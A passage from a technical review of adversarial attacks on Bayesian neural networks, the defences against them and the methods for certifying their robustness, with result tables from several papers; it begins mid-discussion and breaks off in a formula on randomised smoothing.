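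Feng and colleagues accept the theorem and dispute only the experiments. They observe that the theorem doesn't seem to explain how networks of practical size behave. A zero gradient in an experiment could come from the theorem's mechanism or from a fault in the attack, so they recommend monitoring gradients and raising $\epsilon$ to see whether the attack eventually succeeds. If it doesn't, the attack may be faulty.

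The cats-and-dogs experiment by Smith and Gal had other problems besides the repeated softmax. The code processed clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate groups, and a setting meant for training let the network use each group's statistics, which the detector could have picked up on. The code also clipped the noisy images' pixel values, which ran from 0 to 255, to between 0 and 1. This erased most of their content and made them look alike, so the network had little epistemic uncertainty about them. With the errors fixed, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

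A 2021 paper by Zhang, Hua and colleagues proposed an extra training penalty to make Bayesian networks robust. Its attack used the gradient of one randomly chosen network instead of that of the average prediction. With $\epsilon = 0.16$ on MNIST, accuracy under the many-step attack was 11.4% with the original code and 4.2% with the corrected code.

### New tests of four Bayesian methods

Feng and colleagues then ran their own attacks on four methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field inference and function-space variational inference. The attacker knew the whole model and could draw samples from its posterior. They tested three tasks:

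- **Label prediction.** The attacker tries to make the averaged prediction wrong.
- **Attack detection.** Half of the test images are clean and half adversarial. The attacker tries to make the network wrong about the adversarial images and also confident.
- **Shift detection.** Half of the images are familiar and half come from another data set, such as clothing for a network trained on digits. The attacker lowers the network's uncertainty about the foreign images.

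In both detection tasks, the software rejects the most uncertain images first. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A random detector scores 50. Feng and colleagues give the limits as 87.5 for perfect detection and 12.5 for the worst, but these figures are correct only if accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate. An exact calculation gives about 85 and 15.

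The table shows their results for a small convolutional network on MNIST. The detection scores are for their strongest attack on each task.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, many-step attack | Attack detection | Shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 27.3 | 20.0 |
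| Mean-field inference | 99.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| Function-space inference | 99.3 | 41.9 | 0.6 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 37.2 | 1.1 | not tested | not tested |

No method kept its accuracy under the many-step attack, and the Bayesian networks did no better than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, image changes too small for most people to notice cut a larger network's accuracy from about 94% to between 4% and 5% with each of the three methods that could run at that size. The Bayesian networks had no clear advantage under smaller changes either.

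In attack detection, dropout and the two variational methods scored far below 50. They were more confident about adversarial images than clean ones, so rejecting uncertain images made accuracy worse. This happened even when the attacker tried only to change the predicted label. A hospital that used these methods to send its most uncertain scans to a doctor would mostly send scans that had not been attacked.

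Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was an exception on MNIST, where it scored about 60. This doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' description of all the methods as scoring close to the worst possible. But the advantage was small, and on FashionMNIST it scored 41, which is below chance but better than the other methods' 24 to 29. Better sampling may therefore help with detection, even though it didn't improve accuracy.

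It is hard to say how much more the exact posterior would help. Feng and colleagues took 20 steps of size 0.001 for each sample, a path length of 0.02, compared with about 0.70 in the near-exact runs by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues. With the shorter path, successive samples were probably very similar and may have covered little of the posterior. Feng and colleagues also used a network with only about 100,000 weights, and they leave open whether larger networks sampled this way would be more robust.

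In shift detection, all four methods scored below 50 under attack. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the foreign images, the three methods tested scored between 77 and 81 without an attack and about 15 under attack, the worst possible score. Under attack, the software rejected nearly all the familiar images before the foreign ones.

### Attacks aimed at the uncertainty

An attacker may target a model's uncertainty estimates rather than its answers. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes two goals for such an attack. Raising the uncertainty can overload a hospital with unnecessary checks, while lowering it can make a system accept cases that a person should have reviewed. Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that an attacker can make correct predictions look doubtful and wrong ones look certain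 without changing any predicted class, so a user who sees only the answers wouldn't notice.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes attacks that push either the average prediction or the whole predictive distribution toward a target the attacker chooses. The attacks require only samples from that distribution, so they also work on models whose posterior cannot be computed exactly.

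In one experiment, Arce and colleagues considered a winery that slightly misreports a wine's chemical measurements to a rating agency, which predicts quality with a Bayesian neural network that has three hidden units. They chose a target distribution with twice the original mean and four times the variance. A small change to the measurements raised the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9. The predicted variance also increased, but someone who looked only at that probability would see strong evidence of an excellent wine.

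The attacker didn't need to know everything about the model. In a related test, the attacker tried to raise the wine's expected value from about 1.4 to 3. An attacker who had the training data but not the network's design did about as well as one with full knowledge. When the attacker had only a third of the data, the typical distance from the target was 0.73. With only the seven most informative of the eleven measurements, it was 0.43. With the seven least informative, it was 1.36, not much better than the distance of about 1.6 before the attack.

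Arce and colleagues also attacked a small network that had been trained on MNIST using variational inference. Before the attack, its predictions had low entropy for digits and high entropy for images of letters, as they should. Small changes to the images nearly removed this difference. Raising the uncertainty for digits was easier than lowering it for letters.

Some kinds of uncertainty resist this sort of attack. In a linear regression with plenty of data and a fixed noise level, nearly all the predicted variance is aleatoric, and changing the input can't affect that part. When Arce and colleagues used only ten training examples, the attacker could raise the variance by moving the input away from the data. The increase came from epistemic uncertainty responding as intended to an input the attacker had chosen.

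### Training against attacks

The main practical defence for ordinary networks is adversarial training, which searches at each step for a damaging change to every training example and then trains the network on the changed version. According to Feng and colleagues, this is the only approach whose measured robustness has lasted at the usual perturbation sizes, although methods with formal proofs exist for much smaller perturbations.

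Ledda and colleagues asked whether adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates. Their analysis covers two classes and unlimited data. Let $z$ be the true probability of a class and $\beta$ the amount by which an attacker can shift the predicted probability. Ordinary training leads the network to predict $z$, whereas adversarial training leads it to predict

$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z - 1)$$

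With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the prediction is 0.74 and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. An attacker must therefore shift the prediction further to make the network look certain. Maximizing uncertainty requires pushing the prediction to 0.5, where the answer is about to flip, and adversarial training makes such flips harder. However, the network is underconfident when nobody is attacking it.

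Of 23 adversarially trained image models tested, nearly all were underconfident on clean images. Attacks designed to increase confidence left five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models overconfident on average. Protection against attack also varied between models. One model detected images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, which fell to 0.35 under attack, well below chance. Another model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.67.

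None of the 23 models was Bayesian. Ledda and colleagues measured only the entropy of a single network's output and left epistemic uncertainty and Bayesian networks to future work. Every model had undergone adversarial training, so the experiments don't directly measure how much better adversarial training is than ordinary training.

Combining adversarial training with a posterior raises a further problem. Feng and colleagues object that replacing the training data with attacked versions changes the objective of variational inference, so the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. In Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, the attack becomes part of the model. A probability distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ describes how an attacker might turn a clean input $x$ into $x'$, and the likelihood averages over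 the possible attacks:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \int p(y \mid x', \theta)\,p(x' \mid x, \theta)\,dx'$$

Bayes' rule then gives a proper posterior for this new model. In practice, the software approximates this posterior with variational inference. It also replaces the logarithm of the average likelihood with the average of the logarithms, which is easier to compute but never larger. Adversarial training is the special case with one fixed attack and one set of weights.

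The same framework can also correct for an attack at test time. The software identifies which clean inputs could have produced the one it received and takes a weighted average of the predictions for those. Suppose the received image could have come from a training image of a 3, with a probability of 0.02 under the attack model, or from one of an 8, with a probability of 0.08. Scaled to sum to 1, these give weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If the network gives "3" a probability of 0.95 for the first image and 0.05 for the second, the corrected probability of "3" is 0.23. This method requires access to the training set and the probability of each possible attack, which is often impossible to calculate.

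The table gives the percentage accuracy of several versions on MNIST under the largest attack in the main comparison. The combined attack targets the label first and then the entropy.

| Defence | Clean | Many-step attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 | 53 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 14 | 60 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97 | 70 | 87 |
| Training against a learned attacker | 96 | 60 | 83 |
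| Correction at test time | 89 | 81 | 84 |

Training on a mixture of attacks improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy, but the comparison favours it because the mixture included both kinds of attack in the table, while the adversarial training baseline used only one-step attacks. The network trained against a learned attacker is better evidence that the protection extends to other attacks, because its training didn't assume any particular attack method.

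The predicted probabilities were less impressive than the accuracy. Giving every digit a 10% probability would score a negative log-likelihood of 2.3 in natural logs. The mixture defence scored 0.22 on clean images but 2.88 under the many-step attack, so it gave very high probabilities to its remaining wrong answers. The test-time correction scored 3.46 even on clean images.

The defences also helped in regression. On the wine data, where quality scores run from 3 to 8, the many-step attack raised an undefended Bayesian network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.2. With the mixture defence the error rose from 0.74 to 1.1, and with one-step adversarial training it rose from 0.76 to 6.5. Arce and colleagues tested their framework only on MNIST and two small tables of measurements, so it is unclear whether the framework would work as well for large image models.

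## How can a Bayesian neural network be given a formal robustness certificate?

The defences of Arce and colleagues withstood many of the attacks the team tried, but only a robustness certificate could rule out every attack within a stated set of inputs. To certify an ordinary network, software has to prove that one function behaves safely on the whole set. A Bayesian neural network represents infinitely many functions, so the proof also has to account for a distribution over weights.

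### Bound propagation

Most of these proofs use bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through a network instead of single numbers. For example, a neuron might multiply its input by a weight. If the input is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the weight is exactly 1, the output is between 0.9 and 1.1. If the weight can also vary between 0.8 and 1.2, the smallest output is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the largest is 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. With negative numbers, the extremes can come from other combinations of the endpoints, so the software computes all four products and keeps the smallest and largest.

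Suppose the posterior for this weight is a Gaussian with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 95% of the posterior then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and every weight in that range gives an output of at least 0.72 for every allowed input. The probability that a sampled network's output exceeds 0.5 on the whole input range is therefore at least 0.95. The true probability is almost 1, because every weight above 0.56 is safe, including many outside the range.

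In a full layer, the software adds the lower ends of all the products to get the lower end of each unit's input, and does the same for the upper ends. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the range of the unit's output, which the software passes to the next layer. This method is called interval bound propagation. The final range contains every output that the network can produce, but usually also some that it can't. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, because it treats the two units as if they could vary separately.

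Linear bound propagation keeps track of such connections by enclosing each unit between two linear functions of the input and the weights. In the example, the two copies cancel. The product of an uncertain weight $W$ and an uncertain activation $z$ isn't linear, so the software needs a linear bound for it. If $W \ge W_L$ and $z \ge z_L$, then $(W - W_L)(z - z_L)$ can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

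$$W z \;\ge\; W_L\, z + z_L\, W - W_L\, z_L$$

A similar inequality bounds the product from above. The resulting ranges are usually tighter but take more computation. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020), linear bounds took about five times as long as intervals on a network that gives collision warnings to pilots.

### Safe networks and safe decisions

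Robustness can mean two different things for a Bayesian neural network. Let $T$ be a set of inputs, such as all images within $\epsilon$ of a test image, and $S$ a set of safe outputs, such as those in which the correct class has the highest score. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network is safe on every input in $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, S) = \Pr_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\bigl(f_\theta(x) \in S \ \text{ for all } x \in T\bigr)$$

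Decision robustness concerns the averaged prediction. Write $\hat y(x)$ for the network's decision at $x$, which is the class with the highest averaged probability, or the averaged output if the network predicts a quantity. The decision is robust if

$$\hat y(x) \in S \ \text{ for all } x \in T$$

Suppose there are two classes and the posterior consists of three equally probable networks. Each network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on most of $T$ but only 0.2 in one small region, and the three regions don't overlap. No network is safe on all of $T$, so the probabilistic robustness is 0. But the averaged probability never falls below (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.67, so the decision is robust. The decision can also be wrong when most of the posterior is safe. If 60% of the posterior gives the correct class 0.55 throughout $T$, and the other 40% gives it 0.05 at some input, the probabilistic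 robustness is 0.6, but the average at that input is 0.35 and the decision is wrong.

The three networks also show why checking inputs one at a time isn't enough. At each input, at least two of the three are safe, but none of them is safe at every input.

High probabilistic robustness guarantees a robust decision if the safe networks are safe by a wide enough margin. Suppose 95% of the posterior gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.6 throughout $T$. The remaining 5% can't contribute less than zero, so the average is at least 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, which is above the 0.5 needed with two classes. Decision robustness is more relevant for a system that always averages over networks, while probabilistic robustness matters more for one that draws a single network at random and acts on its output.

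### Covering the posterior with boxes

Call a set of weights safe if the network with those weights is safe on all of $T$. Probabilistic robustness is then the posterior probability of all the safe weights together. The region they occupy has a complicated shape, and even checking one network exactly is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues therefore fill part of the region with boxes:

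1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary up and down by a chosen number of standard deviations.
3. Pass the box and the input set $T$ through the network by bound propagation.
4. Keep the box if every output in the resulting range is safe, and otherwise discard it.
5. After many draws, add up the posterior probability of the kept boxes, counting any overlap once.

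The total is a lower bound on the probabilistic robustness. If the weights have independent Gaussian posteriors with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, a box with limits $l_j$ and $u_j$ has the probability

$$\prod_j \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. Discarding a box doesn't prove that it contains an unsafe network, because the bounds may simply have been too loose.

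*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) added an upper bound. The software uses an ordinary attack to search $T$ for an input on which the sampled network fails, then passes that input through the network together with the whole box of weights. If every output is unsafe, so is every network in the box, and the software subtracts the box's probability from 1. In the one-neuron example, weights between 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of at most 0.44 for an input of 1.1. This is below the target of 0.5, so that box is unsafe.

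Boxes can also bound the averaged prediction. For boxes $J_i$ that don't overlap, the averaged probability of class $c$ is at least

$$\sum_i P(J_i)\,\min_{x \in T,\ \theta \in J_i} p_c(x, \theta)$$

This formula assigns the class a probability of 0 for all weights outside the boxes, while the upper bound assigns it 1. Suppose the boxes hold 70% of the posterior, and the networks in them give the correct class a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. The averaged probability is then between 0.56 and 0.93, which certifies the decision if there are two classes, since the lower bound is above 0.5. If the boxes held only 60%, the lower bound would be 0.48, too low for a certificate. The gap between the two bounds is always at least as large as the share of the posterior outside the boxes.

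Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids this problem because it approximates the posterior with a finite list of networks. Each box can therefore shrink to a single point, and the points together contain all the probability in the approximation. In experiments by Wicker, Patane and colleagues, this also reduced the time per bound from 0.54 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

### How much of the posterior the boxes hold

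For one weight, 99.7% of the posterior lies within three standard deviations of the mean. A box that applies this range to every weight holds much less of the posterior, because the probabilities for all the weights multiply. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate that for 1,000 weights such a box holds less than 8% of the posterior, even in the best case, when it is centered on the mean. For 10,000 weights it holds about two trillionths. Adding boxes doesn't solve this, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

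A wider box contains more of the posterior. To cover 95% of it, a box has to extend about 4.05 standard deviations each way for 1,000 weights and only 5.45 for a million. But bound propagation assumes the worst combination of weights in the box. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs, each equal to 1 and multiplied by a weight with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum has a standard deviation of 1, so it rarely moves more than 4 from its mean. But if each weight can move by four standard deviations, the bounds have to allow for all 100 moving the same way at once, which would shift the sum by 40. With ranges this wide, the software can hardly ever prove that a box is safe.

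Batten and colleagues also found an error in the code for the 2020 paper. The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities of the individual weights within each box, then adds the results across boxes. The code instead added each weight's probabilities across boxes, then multiplied the totals. For example, suppose there are two weights, and one box contains the lower half of both weights' distributions while another contains the upper half of both. Each box holds 25% of the posterior, so together they hold 50%. The code would add the two halves to get 100% for each weight, then multiply these totals to get 100% overall.

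The method is sound, but the error made the published probabilities much too high. For a network with two layers of 512 units, the 2020 paper reported an average bound within 5% of an estimate from sampled networks. With the corrected code and carefully tuned box sizes, Batten and colleagues got an average bound of only 22% for that network.

The 2023 results may have the same problem. Wicker, Patane and colleagues don't mention the error, and Batten and colleagues discuss only the 2020 code. But the 2023 paper's stated settings can't produce its results for variational posteriors, so either the actual settings were different or the probabilities are wrong. In the aircraft study, for example, it used five boxes that extended 2.5 standard deviations each way, for networks with more than 1,000 weights. Five such boxes hold at most 0.002% of the posterior, yet the paper reports lower bounds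 above 98%.

### Aircraft, digits and road signs

The aircraft study is the most complete example of what such certificates could offer. Its forty small Bayesian networks give a pilot one of five recommendations when another aircraft approaches, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Wicker, Patane and colleagues divided the whole input space into 1.8 million regions and bounded the probabilistic robustness in each. They called a region safe if its robustness was above 0.98 and unsafe if it was below 0.05. About 74% of the regions were safe, 21% unsafe and 6% undecided. The computation took 61 hours.

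The system's accuracy was 92%, and the team concludes that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust, counting undecided regions as not robust. If all the wrong decisions were in unsafe regions, the true share is between about 13% and 18%. Strong turns had the worst results, with 53% to 55% of their regions safe, compared with 78% to 80% for the other answers. Wicker, Patane and colleagues suspect the training data contained too few examples of strong turns. A map like this would be useful to a regulator, but someone needs to recompute the figures first.

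The study's results for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are more credible because they don't depend on box size. In a coarser test of decision robustness, networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had a higher average lower bound than the variational networks. The gap between their upper and lower bounds averaged 0.11 but reached 0.72 for some inputs. The variational networks had an average gap of 0.08, which would require boxes that hold at least 92% of the posterior.

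On MNIST, the team certified a variational network with one hidden layer of 128 units and about 100,000 weights. Over 1,000 test images, the average lower bound on the correct class's probability stayed above 0.5 when each pixel changed by up to 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this is an average, some images may not have had a certificate at that size.

The same bounds can certify that a network stays uncertain, meaning that no class gets a probability above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the team reports that changes of up to 0.06 per pixel couldn't make the digit network confident about pictures of clothing, but there was no guarantee for changes of up to 0.10. Such a certificate would rule out attacks that make a network confident about images unlike its training data. However, the upper bound assumes that all weights outside the boxes give fully confident predictions,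 so a threshold of 0.4 requires the boxes to hold at least 60% of the posterior. Five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations hold practically none of it in a network of this size.

The largest network had 471,000 weights and distinguished two German road signs. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the team certified that the network would classify 54% of 250 test images correctly. It also certified that the network was uncertain about 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign ones. But the team could only certify a network specially trained for the purpose, and that training reduced accuracy on ordinary signs from 98% to 72%, which makes the network's uncertainty about noise less impressive.

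Wicker, Patane and colleagues also suggest certifying high epistemic uncertainty by showing that, for every class, only a small share of the posterior predicts that class throughout $T$. This isn't sufficient. If nearly all of the posterior sits on one network that confidently changes its prediction partway across $T$, no class has a high probability of being predicted throughout $T$, but there is almost no disagreement between networks and so almost no epistemic uncertainty.

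### Boxes that grow

Batten and colleagues cover more weights with each sample by enlarging its box. They start with a small box, check it, and enlarge it step by step until the check fails, keeping the last box that passed. A second version uses gradients to choose the direction of growth. For example, if the single neuron's output must stay above 0.5, raising the weight only helps, so the box grows further upwards than downwards.

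They prove that a growing box is never worse than a fixed one built around the same sample, since both start from the same box. They make the same claim for the gradient version, but its first box is already larger and could fail where the smaller one passes. In practice, the gradient version gave the best results. The table shows the average lower bound on probabilistic robustness, in percent, with the same number of bound-propagation runs for each method.

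| Network | Largest change per pixel | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Gradient version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, one layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, two layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, two layers of 512 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST, two layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

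The improvement is large for networks with one hidden layer and small for bigger ones. The CIFAR-10 test allowed no change to the image, so its result means only that, on average, at least 36% of the posterior provably classifies the original image correctly. Even in this test, only the last three layers had uncertain weights.

Boxes can hold half the posterior probability, even in the networks with more than 100,000 weights, because most of the MNIST posteriors are very narrow, with standard deviations of around 0.00001. A box can then extend many standard deviations before the outputs change much. But the sampled networks are also nearly identical, so the certificate hardly differs from one for a single ordinary network.

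Every certificate for a Bayesian network applies to the approximate posterior that the software uses, and nobody has certified the exact posterior of a network of useful size. Narrow distributions are easier to certify, so an overconfident approximation may get a stronger certificate than a more accurate one because it leaves out networks that would fail. Mean-field inference, for example, can be overconfident between clusters of data. The certificate is still correct for the deployed system, which uses the same approximation, but it isn't evidence that the decision would hold under a posterior that captured more of the uncertainty.

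### Averaging one layer at a time

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, certify decisions without boxes of weights. Their method uses dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into a sequence of smaller ones. It starts at the last layer and averages over the weights of one layer at a time. Let $V_k(z)$ be the expected final output when $z$ is the vector of values leaving layer $k$. With $W_{k-1}$ for the weights that lead into layer $k$ and $\phi$ for the activation function, the recursion is

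$$V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W_{k-1}}\bigl[V_k\bigl(\phi(W_{k-1}\,z)\bigr)\bigr]$$

After the last step, $V_0(x)$ is the averaged prediction for the input $x$. The recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent, as they are in mean-field inference.

The single neuron's weight has a mean of 1, so its averaged output equals the input and lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The box gave a range of 0.72 to 1.32 for 95% of the posterior and no bound for the rest. For the unit with 100 inputs, averaging cancels the random variation entirely, whereas the box allowed a shift of up to 40.

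ReLU units make the averages more complicated. For a given $z$, each unit's input $\zeta$ is Gaussian with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and its average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, \zeta)] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

For a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this is about 0.40. The function is convex, so any tangent plane lies below it, and the software can also fit a plane above it over a limited range. The method divides each layer's possible values into regions, bounds $V_k$ by linear functions in each region, and passes the bounds back to the previous layer. The certificate covers the whole approximate posterior, including extreme weights, which add only a finite amount because the tails of a Gaussian shrink faster than a linear function grows.

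Adams and colleagues compared their method with one from Berrada and colleagues (2021). The older method uses Lagrangian duality, which replaces a hard worst-case search with an easier problem whose solution bounds the original. It requires every weight to have a limited range, so the tails of the Gaussian posteriors have to be cut off. For a network with two layers of 48 units, a cut at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior probability. The table shows the largest change per pixel that each method could certify, averaged over 100 test images.

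| Network | BNN-DP | Berrada and colleagues, cut at 5 deviations | Berrada and colleagues, cut at 3 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer of 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0090 | 0.0102 |
| MNIST, one layer of 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0073 |
| MNIST, three layers of 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |
| FashionMNIST, one convolutional layer and one layer of 64 | 0.00065 | 0.00112 | 0.00122 |

BNN-DP certified larger changes than the older method on fully connected networks, even though its guarantee covers the whole approximate posterior. On convolutional networks, the older method certified larger changes, but only for the part of the posterior that remained after the cut. It also took 300 to 550 seconds on the FashionMNIST convolutional networks, compared with about four seconds for BNN-DP.

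For networks that predict a quantity, the comparison measures the width of the range of averaged outputs that each method cannot rule out, so smaller is better. On noisy samples from a two-dimensional sine function, the width for one layer of 64 units was 0.04 with BNN-DP and 0.8 with the older method with a cut at three standard deviations. For three layers of 256 units, the widths were 14 and 2,882. BNN-DP's range was about 200 times narrower, but still too wide to be useful for predicting a sine wave.

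The certified image changes are also small. A change of 0.015 is about four of the 255 brightness levels, while the attacks by Feng and colleagues changed MNIST pixels by up to 0.3.

### Guarantees from a random sample

Software can also estimate probabilistic robustness by checking a random sample of networks. In 2019, Cardelli and colleagues used statistical methods to obtain bounds that hold with probability $1 - \delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows how such a bound can work. Draw $n$ networks independently from the posterior and verify each one on all of $T$. If a share $\hat p$ of them is safe, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

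$$P_{\text{safe}} \;\ge\; \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If 970 of 1,000 networks are safe and $\delta$ is 0.01, the probabilistic robustness is at least 0.92. When the verifier can't decide whether a network is safe, one can count it as unsafe and the bound still holds.

Wicker, Patane and colleagues argue that statistical bounds may not be enough for safety-critical uses, where people need guarantees with no chance of error. But $\delta$ can be made very small with little extra work. With 10,000 sampled networks, a $\delta$ of one in a billion lowers the estimate by only about 0.03. The number of samples needed also doesn't depend on the number of weights, whereas the share of the posterior in a box shrinks exponentially as the number of weights grows. A one-in-a-billion chance of an unlucky sample is a minor concern compared with the possible errors in the approximate posterior.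 The main limitation is that software still has to verify every sampled network, which is hard for large ones.

A system can avoid sampling error by using the same list of sampled networks for every prediction. The software then bounds each network's output on $T$ and averages the bounds. If the averaged lower bound for the correct class is higher than the averaged upper bound for every other class, no input in $T$ can change the decision. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021) use this kind of certificate in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*. They note that only a statistical guarantee is possible if the system draws new weights for each prediction.

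### Training for a certificate

Wicker, Chen and colleagues also developed a training method that makes Bayesian networks easier to certify. They change the likelihood so that it depends on the worst input near each training example as well as on the example itself:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \lambda\, p_y(x, \theta) + (1 - \lambda) \min_{|x' - x| \le \epsilon} p_y(x', \theta)$$

In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 0.25. Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on a training image but only 0.40 on the worst nearby image, while another gives 0.90 and 0.80. Their likelihoods are 0.54 and 0.83, so Bayes' rule favours the second network even though it is less confident about the original image. The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so the software uses a lower bound from interval propagation. The bound has gradients, so the method works with variational inference,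 SWAG and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Networks with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of zero on MNIST for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, although some of them resisted projected gradient descent. Adversarial training raised accuracy under that attack to around 80% but left the certified accuracy at zero. The bounds were too loose to rule out an attack on any image, which doesn't mean that an attack exists for every image. Certified training achieved at best about 75% certified accuracy on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10 it achieved about 50% for changes of up to 1/255, with an ordinary accuracy of around 60%.

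Wicker, Chen and colleagues describe the new likelihood as a well-defined probability, but the worst nearby input is different for each label, so the values for all labels needn't add up to 1. Suppose the probability of the first of two classes varies between 0.40 and 0.95 near an image. The worst case is then 0.40 for the first class and 0.05 for the second, which add up to 0.45. This likelihood still gives a usable distribution over weights, but that distribution isn't the posterior of an ordinary model of the labels.

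Certified training also seemed to improve uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar images. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the networks were more confident about images of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. Certified training reversed this for two of the three inference methods, but it also made the networks less confident about CIFAR-10 images. The comparison used expected entropy, which leaves out disagreement between networks, and didn't include calibration error.

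### Safety over time

A network that controls a machine makes many decisions, and small risks accumulate. If the controller draws new weights at every step and 1% of the posterior is unsafe, the chance of drawing only safe weights for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This chance approaches zero as the number of steps grows. High probabilistic robustness is therefore not enough for a controller that keeps sampling new weights.

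Lechner and colleagues (2021) address this by searching for sets of weights that are provably safe and changing the posterior to give all other weights a probability of zero. A proof that the system stays safe forever can rely on a set of safe states that it never leaves. For example, suppose a heating controller with any allowed weights keeps a room between 18 and 22 degrees for the next minute if the room starts in that range. By induction, the room stays in that range forever, whichever allowed weights the controller draws.

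Their method uses mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation technique. According to Batten and colleagues, this restricts it to small networks. Cutting off the posterior also changes the network's output. Some of the removed weights may fit the training data well, so the predictions of the remaining networks can vary less than the data justify.

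## How do uncertainty estimates compare with robustness certificates?

A 90% probability for a diagnosis is an estimate of how likely the diagnosis is to be right. A robustness certificate proves that no small change to the scan could alter the diagnosis, and the proof can hold even if the diagnosis is wrong. The table compares the two in general terms.

| | Uncertainty estimate | Robustness certificate |
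|---|---|---|
| Claim | How likely the prediction is to be right | The prediction can't change |
| Inputs | Typical cases from some population | Every input in a stated set, usually close to one original |
| Assumptions | A suitable prior, likelihood and architecture, a good approximation of the posterior, and new data like the old | The attacker stays within the set, and the network computes what the proof assumes |
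| Computation per prediction | One pass to several hundred | One pass to about 100,000, or a search that may take too long to finish |
| Usual failure | A confident mistake | No certificate for a prediction that is in fact stable |

Users can usually tell when a certificate fails, because the software can't complete the proof and returns nothing. A confident mistake looks like a confident correct answer, so a failed uncertainty estimate goes unnoticed until someone learns the truth. However, a certificate covers only the changes that someone chose to consider, and these may have little to do with what goes wrong in practice.

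### Averaging over noise instead of weights

Randomised smoothing is a certification method that resembles Bayesian prediction. It runs the network on many copies of an input, each with different random Gaussian noise added, and returns the class predicted most often. A Bayesian neural network also combines many predictions, but it varies the weights instead of the input.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning class stays the same if the input moves by less than

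$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

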